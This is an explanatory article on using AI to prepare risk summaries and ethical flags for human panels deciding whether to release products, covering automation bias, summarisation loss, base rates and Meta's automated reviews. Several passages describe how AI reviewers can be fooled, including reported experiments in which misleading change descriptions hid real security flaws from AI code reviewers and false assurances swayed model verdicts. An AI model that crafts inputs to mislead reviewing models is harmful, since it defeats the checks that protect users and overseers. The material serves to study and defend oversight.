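# AI-assisted human review of deployment decisions: risk summaries, ethical flags and automation bias

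## What does it mean for AI to assist a deployment review?

In a deployment review, people decide whether a new product feature or AI model is safe and acceptable enough to release. Reviewers have always worked from material that others prepared, such as test results, legal memos and complaints about earlier versions. Increasingly, an AI system prepares part of that material. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can summarize the test results, flag the worrying ones and propose a verdict. The reviewers then decide using that output, sometimes with little other information.

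A hypothetical company has built a chatbot feature for users aged 13 to 17. It helps with homework, remembers earlier conversations and will chat about anything else. Testers posing as teenagers have produced 4,000 pages of logs, and a panel of five must decide by Friday whether the feature may launch. Even if they split the logs, at two minutes a page each member would need nearly 27 hours, which none of them has. So they read a two-page AI-generated summary instead. It lists four risks, marks eleven conversations for attention and ends with the words "approve, with monitoring".

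The panel is making a *deployment decision*, which is a decision to release, widen, restrict or withhold a product feature or an AI model. Letting only a developer's own staff use a new model also counts. The five members are *reviewers*, a term that also covers anyone who advises them. The chatbot feature is the *assessed system*, and the AI that produced the two pages is the *reviewing model*. These two have separate names because both may be language models, and a company could use the same one for both jobs.

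The two pages are a *risk summary*, a machine-written digest of the evidence about what could go wrong. Each of the eleven marks is a *flag*, a machine-made sign that a case may break a rule or raise a risk. It is an *ethical flag* if it refers to a stated ethical principle, for example that the chatbot must not encourage a child to keep secrets from a parent. "Approve, with monitoring" is a *recommendation*, a proposal for the decision itself. The recommendation is the most conspicuous part of the output, and the panel can easily overrule it. But the summary may well influence the decision more, because the panel cannot easily dispute its account of the logs without another account to compare it with.

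An ethical flag refers a concern to someone else for review, and humans raised such flags long before machines did. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of reviewing at the machine-learning conference ICML, reproduces the form that its reviewers fill in. A box on the form sends a paper to a separate ethics review. The form then asks what expertise the ethics reviewer should have, such as privacy and security or discrimination, and asks for the concern in detail. Ticking the box passes the paper to another reviewer with a reason, without deciding anything about the paper itself. A machine-made flag that neither goes to a reviewer nor gives a reason is much less useful.

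### Why use a machine here

The most obvious reason to use AI in a deployment review is volume. Without the reviewing model, a panel faced with 4,000 pages would probably read only fifty, chosen by whoever had time. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a similar problem at a university, where a language model triages and ranks applications to an undergraduate research program and staff make the final decision.

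The other reason is consistency. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* points out that human grading varies with the time of day and the reviewer's fatigue. A panel member may therefore unknowingly apply different standards to a log read in the morning and one read in the evening. Committees that approve research on human subjects have the same problem. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects proposals for using AI in their work, including checking new applications against the committee's past decisions and its institution's policies. According to one of the studies it cites, AI can make ethics review more consistent, but human oversight remains crucial.

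Volume is the stronger of these reasons. Consistency helps only when the standard is right. A model that mistakes teenage slang for joking will do so in every conversation, whereas five tired people will make their mistakes in different places. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that the variability of human performance, which designers tend to treat as a liability, is an asset, and that few of their remedies would work without it. The application-review paper proposes testing whether the model with human verification is at least as fair and consistent as the humans were alone. This more modest test also seems right for a release panel.

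### Where the machine can sit

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, started from the observation that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their model treats analysing information and choosing an action as separate functions, which a designer can automate to different degrees. A release panel could let a machine analyse the information and still make every decision itself. How much that leaves to the human reviewers depends on where in the review the machine is used, and on how much they still see of the logs or the feature itself rather than an account of them.

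AI can assist a deployment review before the panel meets, when the product team has to describe who will use its feature, what data it stores and what the testers tried. A model can draft those answers from the design documents, or look for gaps in answers that the team wrote. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* lists a similar use in research ethics, where a model checks a submission for completeness, suggests a category and marks missing details. The panel can still open every log, but it may no longer get the team's own account. By clicking "accept" on a drafted paragraph, the team may miss a gap that it would have noticed if it had to write "we did not test in Spanish" itself.

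The next task is *sorting cases*. A company with dozens of changes a month cannot convene a panel for each, so a model may send the chatbot for teenagers to a full panel and let a new button colour through. Deciding which cases the model settles and which go to a reviewer is called *routing*. Reviewers examine the cases sent to them directly but don't see the others, so a feature that the model wrongly sorts as trivial never goes to a panel.

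In the invented case, the panel's reviewing model processes all 4,000 pages before any human looks at one. The reviewers see the eleven flagged conversations directly, if they open them, and the other pages only through the summary. A well-made summary may be so easy to read that they learn little from it. Bainbridge (1983) raised this concern about industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation*, wondering how much an operator would learn about the process from a display so good that he could take it in without thinking.

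Another arrangement is *advising during the decision*. The panel has access to the logs, and a model answers questions about them and offers a recommendation while the members deliberate. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, found that this was the most common role for AI in the studies it covered, with 16 systems, mostly in health care. Users kept the final authority, but the system's output could influence their decisions. Panel members can read the logs themselves, but they have already seen the model's recommendation when they choose which ones to open.

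The panel could also decide first. It reads what it can of the logs, writes down a provisional verdict on Wednesday, and gets the reviewing model's output on Thursday as a second reading. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this order human-first and the more familiar one, in which the recommendation comes before any human judgment, AI-first. Human-first reviewers see the evidence unfiltered, but only as much of it as they have time to read. If they wrote "launch" and the model's output is "withhold", they have to explain why it differs from the verdict they reached on their own.

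Last, the reviewing model can *check the final report*. After the panel decides and writes down its reasons, the model compares them with the logs and company policy and lists the claims that lack support. The panel still sees first-hand everything it would have seen without AI, but it also saves the least labour. A panel relieved by a clean result may forget that a check limited to the report's claims will not find risks the report leaves out.

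Companies can combine these uses of AI, and the effects add up. If a model has drafted the form, sorted the case and made the first pass, a person may first encounter the teenage chatbot as a two-page document, even though no single step looks like handing over the decision. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns designers that the degree of automation in a decision support system is a social and ethical matter as well as a technical one. The warning also applies to whoever sets up the panel's workflow.

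### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence and over one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error.

People make a *commission error* when they follow wrong advice from a machine. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on decision aids, Skitka describes people who follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the risk summary says "age check effective in all runs", but the panel also has an engineer's appendix recording that the testers switched the age check off in a third of them. The panel makes a commission error if it approves the launch without opening the appendix, or if it reads the appendix but approves anyway, assuming that the summary already accounts for it. Commission errors can also make the panel too cautious. For example,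 the reviewing model might wrongly flag a homework conversation about *Romeo and Juliet* as romantic content, and the panel might postpone the launch without opening the conversation.

An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose some testers did write in Spanish after all, and in nine of their conversations the chatbot explained how to hide skipped meals from one's parents. The machine flags none of the nine. The panel asks about the eleven conversations it did flag, gets sensible answers and moves on. This error is probably harder for a release panel to guard against than wrong advice, which the panel can at least read and dispute. It is also harder to establish afterwards, because five people sampling 4,000 pages without the machine might have missed the same nine conversations anyway.

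Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or discounting machine output when it is right, and *over-reliance* means accepting it when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". In the review, one of the eleven flags marks a conversation in which the chatbot tells a 14-year-old that her mother would not understand and need not know. The panel, a little bored after three flags about Shakespeare, dismisses it. Correcting one kind of error can worsen the other, since a panel told to distrust flags may also dismiss the correct ones.

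Neither kind of error shows in how the panel behaves. Five people who sign a summary without reading it act the same way whether it is correct or false, and the only difference is in the logs.

The idea comes from control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge noted that a designer who tries to automate the operator away still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring the automatic system. Yet the plant's owners installed that system because it did the job better than the operator. She asked by what standard a human could accept or reject the system's decisions if human judgment was inadequate for making them, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) examined the question in a simulated flight task. People without a computer aid outperformed people with a very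 reliable but imperfect one, although the aided group gave more correct responses overall in a closely similar experiment in Skitka's NASA report.

Researchers still use the term "automation bias" in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate it with incorrect advice and use "complacency" for the failure revealed when advice is missing. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined them in a single theoretical model. Skitka's broader usage, in which automation bias covers errors of both commission and omission, suits a release panel better because the same two pages can contain a false statement about the age check and leave out the Spanish conversations.

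Participants in Skitka's cockpit simulation could check the fallible aid at a glance against accurate gauges on the same screen, while the panel has to check the summary against 4,000 pages. But the panel has days where a pilot may have seconds, and Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. How much that helps depends on how much of the week is left when the summary arrives.

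### What the signature is worth

Five people sign the form on Friday. Part of the reason they are there is public acceptance, not accuracy. As Bainbridge observed, the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The signatures are therefore useful to the company even if the reviewers gave the decision no thought. The central worry about AI assistance in deployment reviews is that people can keep filling in the form, meeting and signing after they have stopped exercising judgment.

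Paperwork is a weak protection against inattention. Plant managers used to make operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention to a steady process, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can just as easily tick "risk summary reviewed" on a checklist without taking in the summary.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight drawn from computer science, psychology and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an "illusion of human control", which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a human presence is not enough by itself. They argue that overseers need access to the relevant information and must be able to detect the telling parts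 of it and interpret them correctly. Overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

The panel does well on some of this. The logs are in a shared folder, so the information is available. One member is a child-safety specialist who reads Spanish and would know at once what advice on hiding skipped meals meant. The panel also has formal authority to refuse. Feasibility is more doubtful, since a refusal on Friday would upset a launch date that other departments have planned around, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. But the panel fails at detection, which makes the rest useless. It reads two pages instead of 4,000, with no flag on the nine conversations, so the specialist never sees the evidence that needed their judgment.

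*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* reports that people still dispute whether the clinician, the system, its developer or someone else is liable when an AI-assisted medical decision harms a patient. A release form can easily seem to settle this question in advance because the specialist's name is on it.

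## How are risk summaries and ethical flags produced, and what do they miss?

The panel reads two pages about the chatbot for teenagers, summarizing logs that are 2,000 times as long. Most of what is left out is harmless to omit, since much of the logs is algebra homework. Several steps that the panel never sees determine whether the other omissions are harmless too.

### From 4,000 pages to two

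Someone first *collects the material*. They export the testers' conversations and perhaps add the engineer's appendix, complaints about an earlier chatbot and the company's child-safety policy. Later steps cannot make up for anything missing here. If the export leaves out all the conversations that ended in a crash, the two-page summary will not mention them, and its readers will see nothing wrong.

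Four thousand pages are probably too much for the model to process at once, so a program splits them into pieces and the model summarises each one. If there are 200 pieces of 20 pages and the model reduces each to half a page, the summaries still total 100 pages. The model then summarises the summaries, turning every ten pages into one, and condenses the resulting ten pages into two. Other long records pose the same problem, such as the training transcripts that Anthropic summarises with AI.

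A detail has to survive all three rounds to reach the panel. If each round keeps it with probability 0.95, it survives all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. If the logs contain twenty telling details, the final version will lack about three on average. The chance that all twenty survive is below 5% if the model loses them independently. For an overall survival rate of 0.95, each round would have to keep a detail with probability 0.983.

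Real loss rates will differ between rounds, and in this set-up the first round loses the most because it shrinks the text forty-fold. A bigger problem is that the losses are not independent, so repetition in the logs protects only against random errors. If the model lost each of the nine Spanish conversations about skipped meals at random with probability 0.14, it would almost certainly keep at least one. But a model that misreads one such conversation as an exchange of recipes is likely to misread all nine.

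Cutting the logs into pieces can also hide a pattern. The feature remembers earlier conversations, so a harmful exchange may stretch over several days. For example, a girl mentions a diet on Monday, the chatbot brings it up on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it suggests a smaller dinner. If these conversations are in different pieces, the summary of each piece looks ordinary, and later rounds of summarizing have nothing alarming to combine.

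The model also scores each conversation for concern, say from 0 to 10, and a program ranks the conversations by score. The panel's eleven flags are the top of such a ranking. The cut-off may be a minimum score, such as 7, or the number of conversations five people can discuss. The panel should know which, because with the second kind of cut-off the list has eleven entries whether the logs contain eleven bad conversations or three hundred.

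Finally, the program can *link each claim to its evidence*, so that a reader who clicks on "age check effective in all runs" sees the log lines behind it. This makes false statements much easier to catch. Readers still need to check the links, because one may lead to a single run in which the age check happened to work. The links also don't show readers what the summary leaves out.

### Summaries that change the tone

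A summary can keep most of the facts and still leave the reader with a different impression than the original would. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), in which six language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over the six models, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. Summaries also favoured the beginning of the text in 10.12% of cases, which would matter for logs in which testers make small talk before they get to anything risky.

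An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), covered only four models and reported a changed-sentiment rate of 21.86%. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues added two models, with changed labels for 27.8% and 26.5% of the product reviews and for 45.9% and 41.9% of the interviews. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2025, so the best current models may well do better, but the two added models were newer than the other four and still did worse.

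The label is a crude measure. In one of the paper's examples, a long review of a tablet starts with praise and ends with the customer disappointed and returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative, which counts as a distortion, although a reader might reasonably call the summary accurate. The labels are also noisy. GPT-4o-mini matched the customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If it erred independently on a review and its summary, even perfect summaries would appear to change the sentiment in about 15% of cases, roughly the rate the first version found for three of its four models on product reviews. The errors are probably not independent, because the two texts are similar, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the true rate could be well below one in four.

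One peer reviewer also objected that the study did not compare the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues conceded that it therefore does not show whether the models are better or worse than people. They argued that what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable, since people could not write summaries at that scale anyway. The same argument would apply to a panel that has to review 4,000 pages by Friday.

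The researchers then tested whether a changed tone affects decisions, using summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The summaries also raised the price they were willing to pay by 4.5%.

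The paper's abstract misleadingly describes this result as people being 32% more likely to buy after reading an AI summary. The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely, and it applies only to summaries with this error. In the four-model version, only about 4% of the product-review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Toning down praise was much more common. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people who see only a summary act on its tone even when it is wrong.

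A release panel also cannot read the originals. But its members have expertise, discuss the case with each other, can open individual logs and will have to answer for the result, while the participants were deciding about a radio. Alessa told UC San Diego that the impact could be much more extreme in a high-stakes setting, and cited healthcare documents and school admissions as examples in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test it, and people may read more carefully when a child's safety is at stake. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to risk review.

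The measure also needs to change. A product-review summary should keep the customer's tone, but a good risk summary should be more negative than the logs as a whole because it should pick out the harm in mostly harmless text. The relevant error is summarizing negative material as neutral. In the first version, this happened in 2.8% to 6.9% of product-review summaries, depending on the model, and in 8.9% to 13.1% of interview summaries. These are shares of all summaries, so the rate among negative originals must be higher.

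Simple fixes did little. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods, including a prompt telling the model to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment. Llama-3-8B, one of the smaller models, changed the sentiment in 15.2% of its product review summaries with this prompt and 14.5% without it. Another method summarised the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and merged the results, much like the layered summary of the logs. It raised the summaries' average similarity to the original texts from 0.843 to 0.910, but the share of summaries that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. A company that uses layered summaries should test both coverage and emphasis, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

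### How a machine raises a flag

A flag requires a test that a machine can apply to every case. The simplest is a *written rule*, such as flagging any conversation that contains a phrase from a list, like "don't tell your mom". Anyone can read the list, and the rule always gives the same answer for the same text. But a list of English phrases misses rewordings like "this can stay between us" and everything in Spanish, and the rule also flags a student quoting a play that contains a listed phrase.

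A *trained classifier* learns from examples instead. People label several thousand conversations as harmful or harmless, and the software adjusts itself until it largely reproduces their labels. It then estimates the probability that each new conversation is harmful, and the company chooses how high that probability must be to raise a flag. A classifier can catch paraphrases that no list contains, but it usually gives no reason for a flag, and it is unreliable on kinds of harm that were missing from its examples. If the chatbot's memory is a new feature, for instance, the company has few old conversations in which a chatbot misused its memory.

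The third option is a *language model as judge*. It receives the conversation and a principle in ordinary words, such as "the chatbot must not encourage a child to keep secrets from a parent", and returns a verdict with a reason. The company can add a principle in an afternoon without labelling thousands of examples. The reviewer can also dispute the stated reason, although that reason may not be what produced the verdict.

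The main weakness of such a judge is that its verdict may depend on how the company phrased the principle. If a flag disappears when "must not encourage" becomes "should never prompt", the model was responding to the wording and not to the policy. One way to test for this is to reword a policy without changing its meaning and compare the verdicts. People have to confirm that the meaning is the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of such judges, annotators rated the equivalence of rewritten policies. A release panel could run a small version of this test with a dozen conversations and three versions of each principle.

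### Who knows whether an ethical flag is right?

To validate a flag, a company needs cases with known answers. It can check "the testers switched the age check off" against the settings, but it has no similar record for "encourages secrecy". Suppose a 15-year-old asks whether he has to tell his parents that he no longer believes in God, and the chatbot replies that this is up to him. One expert may think the chatbot is encouraging a child to keep a secret, while another may think it is respecting his privacy. If two experts disagree on one case in five, a model that copies one of them perfectly will score only 80% against the other. A low score may therefore mean that the model is bad or that experts disagree about the principle.

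Recent tests have mostly given models easier work than matching the decisions of research ethics committees, though those decisions seem a natural source of answers because they are recorded and concern real cases. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, examined whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract ethically relevant information from Japanese research protocols and consent forms, including the study's background and design and the risks and benefits for participants. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on six applications for clinical trials. The models used 32 standard queries to check participant information sheets against the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority, and two blinded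 reviewers assessed the answers. Claude was the most accurate and detected more deviations from the guidance than the others.

Both tests are about what a document contains. Finding the paragraph on risks, or noticing that it is missing, is useful, but it doesn't involve judging whether the risks are acceptable. Neither test measures how often a model's verdict agrees with a committee's decision, which a company would want to know before relying on ethical flags.

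Zhao (2025) reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* that supporters of AI in ethics review often expect models just to flag errors and omissions so that human reviewers can concentrate on harder questions, while critics worry about over-reliance and entrenched bias. *Chat-IRB?* proposes a broader role for models, from screening applications to supporting decisions. Developers would fine-tune these models (train them further) on an institution's own data.

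*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* measured how often models agree with one another by giving five models 60 medical ethics cases, three times each. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 16.7% for Llama-3-8B to 44.4% for DeepSeek-R1, although only the comparisons involving Llama-3-8B were statistically significant. Individual models gave the same answer in all three runs for 85% to 100% of the cases. On average, any two models agreed 79% of the time.

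That figure overstates the agreement, because models that usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. The statistic Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.55 here, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 53%. In roughly one comparison in five, the answer depended on which model the researchers asked. Replacing a model with a cheaper one derived from it can also change the answers. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output) answered "yes" 63.3% of the time in an exploratory run. A company that changes its reviewing model to save money should expect different ethical flags and validate them again.

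### When the problem is rare

Most flags can be wrong even when each case has a clear right answer. Suppose a company screens 10,000 cases, 1% of which contain a serious problem. Its screening tool catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless cases. The tool then catches 90 of the 100 problems, misses 10, and flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Reviewers receive 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15%, are right.

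The table shows what happens if problems are ten times rarer and the flag stays the same.

| Out of 10,000 cases | Problem in 1 of 100 | Problem in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a serious problem | 100 | 10 |
| Problems flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Problems missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 495 | about 500 |
| All flags | 585 | about 509 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | under 2% |

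Reviewers now have almost as much to read, but they find a tenth as many problems, and more than 98% of the flags are false alarms. The share of flags that are correct equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of problems that the flag catches and *f* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly marks. When *p* is small, *f* matters most. The company would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

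This is also why a flag can do well in testing and badly in use. Developers often test on a collection where half the examples are harmful, because real problems are hard to find. The same flag would be right 95% of the time on such a collection. A panel told that "95% of flags are correct" should ask what share of the test cases contained a problem.

The missed problems are hard to find afterwards. At a base rate of 1%, the ten misses are among 9,415 unflagged cases. If reviewers open 100 of those at random, there is a 90% chance that they find none of the ten. A clean spot check of that size is therefore weak evidence that the flag works. Flagging more cases would catch more of the misses but produce more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

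### Evidence from people who want to launch

The product team that wants to launch the chatbot also designed it, chose the testers and wrote the test report. The team can influence the summary without lying. If the report describes thirty successful tests at length and gives the failed one half a sentence, a summary that keeps those proportions will also keep the team's emphasis.

A related weakness is that summaries of many documents can give too much weight to repeated themes. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that Amazon's summaries give too much weight to fake product reviews. They attribute this to algorithms that look for recurring themes, because fake reviews resemble one another more closely than genuine ones do and so create more of those themes. An honest product team could produce a similar effect by accident. If thirty test reports written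 from one template each include the line "no safety issues observed", a summary could emphasize that line over the one conversation in which the chatbot tells a 14-year-old that her mother need not know.

People can also influence an AI reviewer deliberately. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, describe an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI systems that check software changes for security flaws. The experimenters wrote misleading descriptions of the changes and refined them over several attempts. This hid 32 of 33 real flaws from systems in actual use, though cruder descriptions could backfire by raising suspicion. A product team that can run the company's reviewing model on its own documents before submitting them could refine its wording in a similar way, perhaps while thinking of it as editing.

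Human reviewers sometimes notice when the source of a document is odd. Thomas Harter, who chairs a research ethics committee in the United States, says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) that submissions now prompt the reaction "This doesn't sound right or accurate. Who wrote this?" Members concluded that an AI had written some of them because they departed from the institution's usual format. A layered summary removes such clues because the reviewing model writes all of it in its own style. The summary should at least mark which claims come from the product team and which from the logs.

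### Models that make the same mistakes

A company may try to catch errors by having a second model check the first. This helps less if the models have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose each model misses 10 out of 100 serious problems. If their misses are independent, both will miss only about 1. If they always miss the same cases, both will miss 10, and the second model adds cost without catching any more problems. With a correlation of 0.5, halfway between these extremes, both will miss 5 or 6. Whatever the correlation, the company would see the two models agree on the problems they both miss.

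Models of one family probably make somewhat correlated mistakes, because they often share training data and methods, and developers may train one on the output of another. A peer reviewer of the San Diego study raised this problem about GPT-4o-mini, comparing its use as a judge of other models to asking people to proofread their own writing. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen a different and more powerful model as the judge. But one of the models it judged, GPT-3.5-turbo, was also from OpenAI. The star ratings show that GPT-4o-mini is usually right about product reviews, but not whether it makes the same mistakes as the models it judged.

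A company can measure the correlation by running both models on cases with known problems and counting how many problems both miss. If each model misses 10% and both miss the same problems in far more than 1% of cases, their agreement deserves little weight. Ethical flags are harder to test this way because there are no agreed answers to check them against. The 79% agreement in the medical ethics study could reflect sound judgment, shared mistakes or both.

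The biggest concern is a reviewing model from the same family as the system it assesses. If the chatbot treats advice on smaller dinners as friendly support, a closely related model may do the same. Using a model from another developer should reduce this risk but probably won't remove it, since developers train on much of the same public text. A person who reads a sample of the logs without seeing the reviewing model's output will miss different things than the models do, and so may help more than a third model would.

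### Models that trust other tools

Reviewing models often work from the output of other software, such as test results or a security scan. If that output is wrong, the model may repeat the error in more persuasive prose. Liu and Gao tested this with language models that look for security flaws in code. They gave the models short C or C++ functions, along with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The functions came in pairs, one with a real flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it, so the researchers could give a model true or false notes about the same operations and see how its verdict changed. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

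True notes raised accuracy by only 0.02. The effect of false notes depended on their direction. Some gave a *false assurance*, claiming that the code performs a safety check that is actually missing. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Four of seven other models dropped by 13 to 19 percentage points. The assurances cited particular lines, and a model could have refuted them by reading the function it was given.

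A *false alarm*, which claims that a fixed function still lacks its check, had no such effect. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, because the note directed the model to the right place, where it found the check and cleared the function. Models examined the code when a note reported a problem but accepted reassuring notes without doing so.

Some models called nearly everything flawed, which left little room for their detection rate to fall and made them seem immune to false assurances. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its claim, compared with true notes. Across seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts further than false alarms did, by 0.16 on average (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao fixed this hypothesis before running those models, though no outside party recorded the date.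 The study tested isolated functions with invented notes, so the size of the effect in a release review is unknown.

The direction of the effect alone is troubling. In the invented case, the assurance "age check effective in all runs" may have started as output from a testing tool. A reviewing model would probably check a line reporting that the age check had failed, but copy one reporting that it had passed. The model may also be in a worse position than the code auditors, because it can refute the line only if somebody included the engineer's appendix in the material.

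Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. An instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify initially raised accuracy by 0.18, but the gain disappeared on new data. Checklists may make accuracy worse. In a small preliminary test with 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and only 5 or 6 when it had to work through the analyser's notes as a checklist, because it was more likely to call a function safe after finishing the list. A company that gives its reviewing model a long list of ethical principles to tick off should test whether this happens there too.

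Verifying each claim separately worked better. The model checked each note against the code in a separate call, and the auditor then saw which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points and did not lower it when the notes were true. For another model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. Separate checks require an extra call for each claim, so a company that cannot check every claim should start with the reassuring ones.

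## How do companies and regulators use AI to review products before release?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews its products in a similar way to the invented five-person panel, but on a much larger scale. It conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and since 2025 it has automated a growing part of the work. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from leaked documents and Meta's replies to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also given its reviewers an AI assistant, which officially makes no decisions.

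### Meta's human reviews and the order behind them

Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's reviews. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025), teams of reviewers assessed whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Meta could not send an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

The privacy part of this work is legally required. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, put Facebook under a privacy order in 2012. In 2019 the US government accused the company of violating it. Facebook agreed to a stricter order and a $5 billion fine, and a federal court approved the agreement in April 2020. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, announced the approval in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for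 Privacy* (2020).

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces or modifies any product, service or practice. The company must record the safeguards it adopts and the outcome, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection. Products that present a material risk also need a fuller written report, which must list the safeguards the company knew about but didn't adopt, with its reasons. The order's examples of these products include those that use health data and those directed at minors, so a chatbot for teenagers would need the fuller report.

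The order seems to leave Meta considerable room to automate its reviews. The provisions on privacy reviews do not say that a person must carry them out, and they require the company to adjust its privacy program in light of more efficient technology. They also protect only users' information, not users more broadly. In the order, "integrity" means keeping data safe from corruption or unauthorized destruction, whereas Meta's "integrity" reviews deal with violent content and falsehoods. For the chatbot for teenagers, the report would have to cover what the chatbot remembers about a girl's diet, but not whether it suggests that she eat a smaller dinner.

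### The instant decision

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents obtained by NPR. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the areas of risk and the requirements for launch. The team would then verify that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but would still review some, such as those with new risks. NPR reported that the product teams would decide when to ask for a human review. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

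Meta told NPR it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) includes a similar statement from the company, which neither confirmed nor denied NPR's details.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in an interview that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." According to Sherman, people decide in advance what a certain kind of product must do, such as when it must delete data, and write this down as rules. A system then applies the rules so that nobody has to remember them. Anything the system flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person.

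But Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and he named youth protection and AI governance among the first areas for the new process. He and NPR disagree more about what counts as a decision than about the procedure. A rule about health data applies only if the product team answers that its product handles health data. Suppose the team behind the chatbot for teenagers answers "no" because nobody designed it to collect such data. The chatbot remembers who is on a diet, but the rule isn't applied and the system doesn't flag the risk. Nobody outside the product team has considered the problem, even though people wrote all the rules.

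The phrase "low-risk" raises the same difficulty, since Meta has to classify a case before anyone has examined it closely. How much a company can trust this sorting depends on how often it classifies dangerous cases as low-risk, and Meta's public statements don't include this rate.

### Objections from former staff and campaigners

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are evaluated partly on how quickly they launch products, not primarily on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger left before the new system existed, so he cannot say how well it works. But his point about incentives would apply even with a perfect reviewing model, because the model would rely on the team's answers.

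Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She told NPR that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time, but that people must also check the systems. Krieger also saw room for some automation but worried that Meta would push it too far.

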